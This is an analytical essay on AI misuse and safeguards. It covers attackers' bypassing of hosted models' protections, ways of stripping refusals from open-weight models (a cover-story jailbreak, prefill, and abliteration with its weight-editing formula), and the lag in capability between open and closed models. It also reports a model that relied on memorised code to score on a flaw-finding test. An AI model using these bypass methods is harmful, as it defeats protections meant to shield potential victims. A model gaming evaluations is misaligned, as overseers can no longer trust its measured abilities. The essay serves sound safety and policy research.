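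Anthropic's September 2026 report describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what some attackers managed but not what attackers typically do.

The most extensive operation involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with links to the Russian state. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer did. The operator also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

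A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Its automated search for flaws in network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic also banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another operation, the criminals spent roughly three weeks using a victim's stolen API key to attack other organisations.

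The attacker with the fewest resources was a French-speaking activist working alone, without the backing of a state or organised gang. The activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, entirely on stolen keys. They gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and published stolen personal data in a searchable form on the dark web.

All these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, whose cyber safeguards are stricter. That is encouraging, but by the end of the period, Fable 5 had been continuously available to the public for only about two months, and Mythos was never on general sale. Attackers may also have used Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

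Some people clearly switched to weaker models because of the safeguards. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic places in its weakest class, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the subject. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. The safeguards reduced the help this user got from Claude but did not stop the research.

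A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked offline, so it could keep using them after the ban.

### Do safeguards matter if skilled attackers get through?

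A common objection to hosted safeguards is that they mainly burden honest users, because sophisticated actors get through anyway. This follows only if those actors get through often, with little effort or expense, and without being caught, and if they cause most of the harm.

There is little doubt that attackers can bypass hosted safeguards. Testers have repeatedly broken leading models, and attackers have used these models in successful intrusions. How much effort each use takes depends on how quickly the developer finds and blocks the jailbreak. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find requires seven hours of work if it is used once, but only about four minutes per use if it works a hundred times. The repair to Fable 5 in June took about two weeks, which would have given a criminal who found the weakness first enough time to use it many times.

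Attackers also need accounts, but well-funded attackers can keep replacing them despite checks and bans. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the operators quickly moved to a second set. They were collecting Claude's answers to train other models, at a peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day. Content safeguards were more effective in a related case. Z.ai's staff tried to collect Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity, gave up, and switched to two models whose safeguards they considered weaker. An attacker may therefore be able to send as many ordinary requests as it likes but still be limited in how many exploits it can get.

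Detection gives safeguards some value even after a bypass. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that logging was a serious deterrent because attackers who fooled a hosted model still left a record of their methods, goals and targets, which investigators could find later. Saxe thinks the risk of discovery helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run privately. Anthropic used such records from the espionage campaign to warn victims and improve its classifiers.

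Saxe infers the deterrent effect from how little attackers seemed to use AI, and has no direct evidence of attackers who stayed away. The records of the later cases also have gaps. Stolen keys hide who is making the requests but not what they ask for. One platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate sent their requests through a service that kept no data. Anthropic's classifier still caught a request for help applying for a grant to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the company banned the accounts in May 2026. The platform's operator regained access within days, then had the platform use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

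In that case the ban delayed the attacker very little. Bans may hinder other attackers more, especially those who can't easily get new identities or who have to rebuild their tools, but Anthropic's reports mostly describe the accounts it closed and contain much less about what their owners did next. The strongest example of lasting denial is the criminal who never reached the unreleased Claude model, because access to the model itself was restricted.

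A developer also can't infer much about the cases it misses from those it detects. Suppose it catches 800 malicious accounts in a year. If those are 90 per cent of the total, about 90 escaped, but if they are 10 per cent, 7,200 did. The attackers who escape are also probably more careful than those who are caught. A developer could better estimate the share it misses by having testers run realistic attacks through ordinary accounts and counting how many its monitoring catches.

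The same problem affects the trend in Anthropic's data. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by the threat its user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only bans with enough detail to classify, so the accounts aren't a representative sample even of the misuse that Anthropic caught.

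The data suggest that the most skilled attackers are not necessarily the most dangerous users of AI. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The riskiest users stood out because they asked the model to work inside networks they had already entered. The 54 users, out of 832, who used it to move between machines in a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

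This weakens the objection, because safeguards that stop only less skilled people could still prevent serious harm. It also reflects poorly on the safeguards, because the lone activist and the undergraduates got a great deal of help from guarded models. Skill seems to be a poor guide to who will get through. Persistence and a willingness to use stolen accounts may matter more. But the risk score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so we can't tell from their data which attackers cause most of the damage.

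The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. Defenders can use the delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. On this view, a safeguard is useful if it delays enough attackers, even if an intelligence service gets past it on the first day. The delay ends for each attacker when a less guarded model can do the same job. By July 2026, some of those models were hosted ones that FAR.AI could jailbreak for less than $300.

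## What is left of safeguards once the weights are public

A developer keeps some control over a hosted model even when its refusals are weak. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, but its developer hosted the model and could still log requests and close accounts. Z.ai cannot log requests or close accounts when someone runs a private copy of GLM-5.3.

### Which layers survive

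When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it described safeguards that included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but only the training is part of the weights that people download.

Developers can also publish filters alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such tools very valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Filters still work when one party runs the model and another uses it. For example, a bank that uses an open-weight model on its customer-service page can filter what customers ask, and the customers can't switch the filter off.

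Some protections that developers train into a model also survive because the person running it wants to keep them. One is resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent that reads it carry out the attacker's task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that model. The model also resisted attacks developed by CAISI's automated system for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American hosted models. A company that uses GLM-5.2 to read its email has every reason to keep this training, unlike the training that makes the model refuse to write malware, which a criminal would want to remove.

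Developers also lose the ability to withdraw a faulty version. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. As Casper and colleagues note, OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

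A developer can let customers retrain a model without giving up all of its safeguards. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines, lets customers retrain models with their own data and methods while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that fine-tuning services allow worse misuse than ordinary API access, but the provider can still monitor customers and revoke their access.

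### Three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals

Fasano and colleagues reported bypass rates of 64 to 100 per cent for GLM-5.3. Anthropic obtained these rates by trying three methods 50 times each in a simulated setting. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the test, gives the rate for each method.

| Method | What the attacker does | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method on Claude |
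|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Tells the model that it is running a red-team exercise | 64% | Claude refused |
| Prefill | Writes the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already decided to help | 92% | Anthropic's API doesn't allow it |
| Abliteration | Edits the weights to remove the refusals | 100% | Customers don't have the weights |

Only the cover story allows a direct comparison between the two companies' models. Prefill and abliteration fail against Claude because customers can't attempt them through the API. That is an advantage of hosting, but it isn't evidence that Claude has learned to refuse more reliably. Cover stories have worked on Claude before, as they did for the espionage group of 2025. With only 50 attempts, the true rate behind the 64 per cent figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 50 and 76 per cent.

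Abliteration uses a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024). A model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, r, that largely determines whether the model refuses. Someone with the weights can scale r to length 1 and replace each matrix W that writes to these vectors with W − r(rᵀW). The edited matrices can't write anything along r, so the model loses the refusal signal but keeps most of its other behaviour. For example, in two dimensions with r = (0.6, 0.8), an output of (5, 5) has a component of 7 along r. Subtracting 7r leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r.

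Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals using about 2,200 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at a cost of roughly $4,400. It estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The model went from refusing more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests to refusing 2 to 12 per cent, and its performance on science questions did not fall. An attacker may not even have to pay for this work, because other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

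Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Vonk points out that Anthropic's report ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The report describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and doesn't mention the two weeks that Z.ai said it spent on testing and hardening. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, because whatever Z.ai added in those weeks could be removed. The conflict of interest matters more for the report's wording than for its abliteration result, which anyone with a few thousand dollars can check by repeating the experiment on the public weights.

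### Refusals that depend on the wording

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, does not sell models, and its July tests of GLM-5.2 gave a more mixed result. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as developing an exploit, carrying out sabotage or evading security software, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

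GLM-5.2 never refused, however, when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no malicious label, even though a task could run to 300 turns. Each required a working exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A criminal who leaves out the motive can therefore get help without a jailbreak, and so can a security researcher, because nothing in such a task distinguishes the two.

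In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how many relevant terms its answers contained, but not whether the answers were correct.

The American models in these safeguard tests had their developers' classifiers switched on, as they would for an ordinary customer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so any filters on Z.ai's service did not apply. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker would face with each model, but it doesn't isolate how well the developers trained their models to refuse. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, and it calls its results a lower bound because they measure how easily people can misuse the model by prompting alone.

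These tests can't show whether Z.ai's two weeks of hardening made GLM-5.3 safer than its predecessor. In its September assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities, CAISI called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. The results Vonk quotes from that assessment come from tests run with the American models' safeguards off. To measure the effect of the hardening, someone would need to give both GLM models the same malicious requests, cover stories and exploit tasks.

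### Leaving the knowledge out

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer could instead try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The most direct way is to filter the relevant material out of the training data. Refusals leave that knowledge in the model, but after filtering, an attacker who removes them still has to teach the model the missing subject.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on text about such threats. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Existing defences added after the main training had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. The filtering did not harm the models' unrelated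 abilities. Casper and colleagues report that it used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 books, which is a lot of specialised text for an attacker to collect. The attack would need little computing, however. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ in total, which one modern data-centre chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do in about nine hours. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to find and prepare the right text. An attacker might also manage without retraining, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or retrieved by search.

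Casper and colleagues cite a study that found data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, which suggests that the details of the method matter. They also conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering domain is a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic or filtering to make a model less toxic or more inclined to refuse. It is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each document, and GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

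Biology suits this approach because much of its dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings. Thinking Machines gives the examples of protocols, reagents, conditions and results, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. A developer can remove those documents and still sell a useful general assistant. Thinking Machines treats this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that a capable enough model might reconstruct what the developer left out.

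Exploit development is much harder to separate from legitimate work. Writing an exploit requires knowledge of how programs use memory, how compilers work and how to diagnose a crash. A good programming assistant needs the same knowledge, and Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models. A developer who filtered out all of this knowledge would make the model less useful to programmers and security teams. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

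An attacker could also restore a missing cyber skill more easily than a missing biological one. A computer can test an attempted exploit within seconds, so the attacker can retrain a model by letting it practise and rewarding its successes. Testing a biological protocol takes a laboratory, materials and often days or weeks.

### Training against later modification

A developer who has already trained a model on dangerous material can try to make the knowledge hard to recover. Unlearning methods train the model to perform badly on the dangerous subject. Tamper-resistant training also simulates an attack. In one common design, the developer repeatedly copies the model, retrains the copy on dangerous examples and measures how much ability returns. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less, while training it to keep its ordinary abilities.

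The weakness of this design is that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and an attacker can use other data, a different learning rate or more steps. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining burdensome. In the *Deep Ignorance* comparison, these later-stage defences withstood less than a tenth as much retraining as filtered models did.

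Like filtering, the method suits biology better than cybersecurity, and for much the same reason. A developer can try to make a model hard to retrain on virology while leaving it easy to adapt to most office work. But customers who download an open-weight model often want to retrain it on their own code, and a model that is easy to retrain on code would probably also be easy to retrain on exploits. Blocking both would remove one of the main reasons for publishing the weights.

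### Testing the worst case before release

Worst-case testing helps a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it doesn't make the model harder to modify. The developer retrains the model as an attacker would, then measures how dangerous the result is.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The training included web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the hacking tasks. The retrained model performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

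Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It retrained them to comply with harmful requests and found that the retrained models gave no more help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which examined the same subjects. In its account of these tests, Thinking Machines gives no scores and doesn't state how much retraining it did, so outsiders can't judge how hard it tried to make the models dangerous.

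Both companies found the retrained models acceptable largely because they were no more dangerous than models people could already use. That reasoning is harder to apply when a developer's model is ahead of other open models, as GLM-5.3 was in cybersecurity. It can also allow small increases in danger to compound over successive releases. Tests can only include methods the testers know about, and an attacker two years later may have better training techniques and tools to use on the same weights.

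Worst-case testing, unlike filtering, is in one respect easier to do well in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can run an exploit against an isolated machine and see whether it works. In biology, they usually have to rely on written questions and plans, because testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon would mean attempting part of the work. But a developer that gets a bad result in biology has more options, since it may be able to filter the data and train again. After a bad result in cybersecurity, the developer may have no good way to remove the skill, and would then have to delay releasing the weights or offer only hosted access.

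### Whom a removable safeguard might stop

Removable refusals may still be worth including, because many people who might misuse a model won't bother to remove them. An opportunistic user may not know what abliteration is, may not want to rent several expensive chips, or may give up after the first refusal. Companies that serve the model unchanged also keep its refusals by default. Refusals hinder skilled defenders relatively little, since a security team can remove them too if they get in the way.

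CAISI's results offer some support for this. If GLM-5.2 refused a plainly malicious request, a person who then tried a well-known public jailbreak would usually have got another refusal or a poorer answer. Some users of hosted models have also settled for less when they met an obstacle. The bird-flu researcher, for example, switched to weaker Claude models.

The main argument against relying on such refusals is that one person can remove them for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most of the people using these models for that purpose presumably did not do the retraining themselves. A modified copy of GLM-5.3 needs much more hardware than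 an image model, which should slow its spread, but a company willing to host it could offer it through an ordinary website.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also did not refuse exploit requests that stated no motive, so users making such requests had no refusal behavior to remove.

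None of this evidence measures deterrence directly. CAISI and Anthropic tested how models responded to prompts that experts had chosen. They didn't observe how ordinary people reacted to a refusal, how long those people kept trying, or whether they looked for a modified copy of the model.

A randomised experiment could measure part of the effect that a model's refusals still have once its weights are public. Researchers could recruit people who have basic computing skills but have never written an exploit, and ask them to break into an isolated practice machine. One group would get the original open-weight model and no access to modified versions. Another would get a copy without refusals. A third would start with the original model but could search the internet for anything that helped. Suppose that 10 per cent of the first group succeeded, 40 per cent of the second and 35 per cent of the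 third. The refusals would then have stopped 30 people in every 100 if no modified copy were available, but only 5 in 100 under the third group's more realistic conditions.

Such an experiment would miss people who stop when a refusal reminds them that they are breaking the law, because the participants would know they had permission. Field data could fill some of the gap. Researchers could compare downloads of the original and modified versions, although security researchers and hobbyists download both. After real attacks, investigators could also record whether the attacker used an open-weight model and whether somebody had removed its refusals. Better refusals would be worth the developers' effort if most opportunistic attackers turned out to be using unmodified models. If most were using modified ones, the decision to publish would have to depend almost entirely on how dangerous the model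 is without its refusals.

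## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Once an open-weight model's refusals are removed, only its abilities limit how dangerous it is. The best open-weight models have tended to match what hosted models could do some months earlier, and this capability lag limits the head start that defenders can get. If a company gives defenders a model in April and another company publishes the weights of an equally able one in August, attackers can have the same ability from August, however well the first company guards its model. Jailbreaks and stolen accounts can end the head start sooner.

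### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method is to find the earliest hosted model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model and count the days between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, so 64 days was the lag at release. Raschka also counted to 3 December, the day he was writing, and got 93 days. This second figure measures how old the best openly available ability was on that day, and it grows until a better open-weight model comes out.

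Any error in a model's score distorts the estimate of how many months it trails. The research group Epoch AI combines cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which the best hosted models rose from 157 in March to 171 in October, about two points a month. If an open-weight model is scored four points too low, it will look about two months further behind than it is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some models' scores on this index come from only a few tests.

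### Estimates for cybersecurity

AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, taking programs apart and breaking encryption. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with no security training, while the eight hardest usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Given five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

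The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has failed to sustain a long plan.

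In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Most of the apparent widening since July arises because Epoch AI counted back from October, whereas AISI counted from the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the model was then about four to six months behind, which is within AISI's range.

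On exploit building alone, GLM-5.3 came very close to Claude Mythos Preview. In each ExploitBench task, the model receives a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and its patch, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too small to rank the two models. The lag on this skill was just under five months, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement.

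Scores from other testers are consistent with Anthropic's result. ExploitBench's own scoring gives credit for partial progress, using 16 markers that range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. On that scale, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent, while Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. Different teams produced these scores, and the test setup can shift a result by a few points. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in one it ran with AISI.

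That joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested an earlier Moonshot model released in July. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, but none of its exploits for the 41 flaws could run arbitrary code. The leading American models managed this for 20 of the flaws on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best hosted models did so six or seven times. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

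Kimi K3.1 Pro, a retrained version of Kimi K3, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. One, "Doing Life", simulates a small company with antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods disabled and cryptographically signed network traffic. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished the hardest network. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot sells refused nothing.

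Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the lag between closed and open-weight models had stayed about the same since July. In July, it had warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By November, open-weight models had largely repeated those jumps, at least in these tests.

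### Why the estimates differ

All the lags below run from the hosted model's release to the publication of the open-weight model's weights.

| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Hosted model with a similar score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Finding software flaws | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
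| Building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.7 |
| Attacks on better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4.9 |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability but almost five in network attacks. By contrast, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the average general lag rising from about three months in October 2025 to four months for January to May 2026, while AISI's estimates of the cybersecurity lag fell.

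The lag also differs between stages of an attack. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, the test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. An attacker with GLM-5.3 could therefore find flaws about as well as someone with Mythos 5, but would more often fail to turn them into working attacks. Long attacks are harder still because one step that the model can't complete may stop everything after it.

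A test can also be too easy to show a difference, so an open-weight model can appear to have caught up when it hasn't. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model properly. Epoch AI later explained that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in exploit building. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody should use a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark is suited to a particular era.

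Even among the newer tests, the top-scoring hosted model varies. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57.2 to 40.7 per cent) but lower on a collection of hacking puzzles (65.6 to 70.5 per cent).

All these estimates use public dates, and companies finish models before they announce them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues in *How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, release dates understate how far the Chinese laboratories trail in what they can build. For defenders, though, the date they get access matters more. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, tests it for three months and gives it to defenders in April, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in August. The laboratories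 are seven months apart, but defenders have a head start of only four months, unless the company used the model to find and report flaws during testing.

Benchmarks can also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the results affect its share price. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. AISI's estimates are less exposed to this problem because it writes its own tasks, although it has published descriptions of some.

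Other weaknesses in these tests affect hosted models too. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparison, but this won't help it find a flaw that was always there. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in hosted models. "The Last Ones" had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whichever model was attacking. Such tests can exaggerate what both kinds of model would do to a well-defended company and still give a fair estimate of the lag between them.

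Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, by moving between machines, repairing its own scripts and extracting the target data. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

### Downloading a model and running it

Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but few people can run them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The recommended setup is 64 accelerators, the chips that run large AI models. Anthropic's work on removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour, or about $3,000 a day. A successful ransomware gang could afford this for a week, but the nineteen-year-old from the hospital example probably could not. GLM-5.3 has only about a quarter as many parameters, so publishing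 its weights enabled more people to build exploits than publishing a model of Kimi K3's size would have.

Paying a company that already runs the model and shares its chips among many customers is much cheaper than paying for the chips oneself. From the developers' advertised rates, AISI calculated that one long run at "The Last Ones", using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12; in the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. But the company could keep records of the requests, so an attacker who wants to avoid this has to pay for the chips.

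Low prices help attackers most when a model succeeds only some of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed "Doing Life" in three attempts out of ten, so an attacker could keep trying. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If failed runs cost the same, each success would cost about $140 in total. Repeated attempts help less when the model always stops at the same obstacle, even at $1.19 a run. On a real network, each failed attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

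The lag is longer for people who have only a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models' performance within a year. That finding was about general ability, and nobody has published an equivalent for exploit building. Lambert expects models with dangerous cyber skills to keep getting smaller, which would make them easier to run and modify.

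### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the lag by reducing how much the follower has to discover for itself, but how much it has done so is disputed. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House argued that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills. The technology news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. That is plausible if safeguards on hosted models prevented distillers from collecting answers about hacking, so that the distilled model gained general skills but few hacking skills.

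GLM-5.3's progress is harder to explain by distillation. Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and only extended the later training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. KrASIA reported that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, and Z.ai announced the two models 59 days apart. Lambert points out that nobody can simply distil the practice environments or the systems for running them at scale. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so Z.ai had little opportunity to learn exploit building from its answers. Distillation may still have helped with other skills, and Lambert mentions research showing that simple methods can extract leading models' hidden reasoning. But stopping distillation altogether probably wouldn't have kept GLM-5.3 far behind.

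American export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai and Moonshot both attribute their latest gains partly to using more computing power in later training, so tighter limits could hurt them at the stage where they have recently improved most. But they reached these results with the chips they had, and Lambert thinks Z.ai uses computing power much more efficiently than its American rivals. No one can observe how far behind these companies would have been without the controls. The controls also don't slow American developers of open-weight models. The best of those models, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind in general ability when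 its weights came out on 1 December, by Raschka's count.

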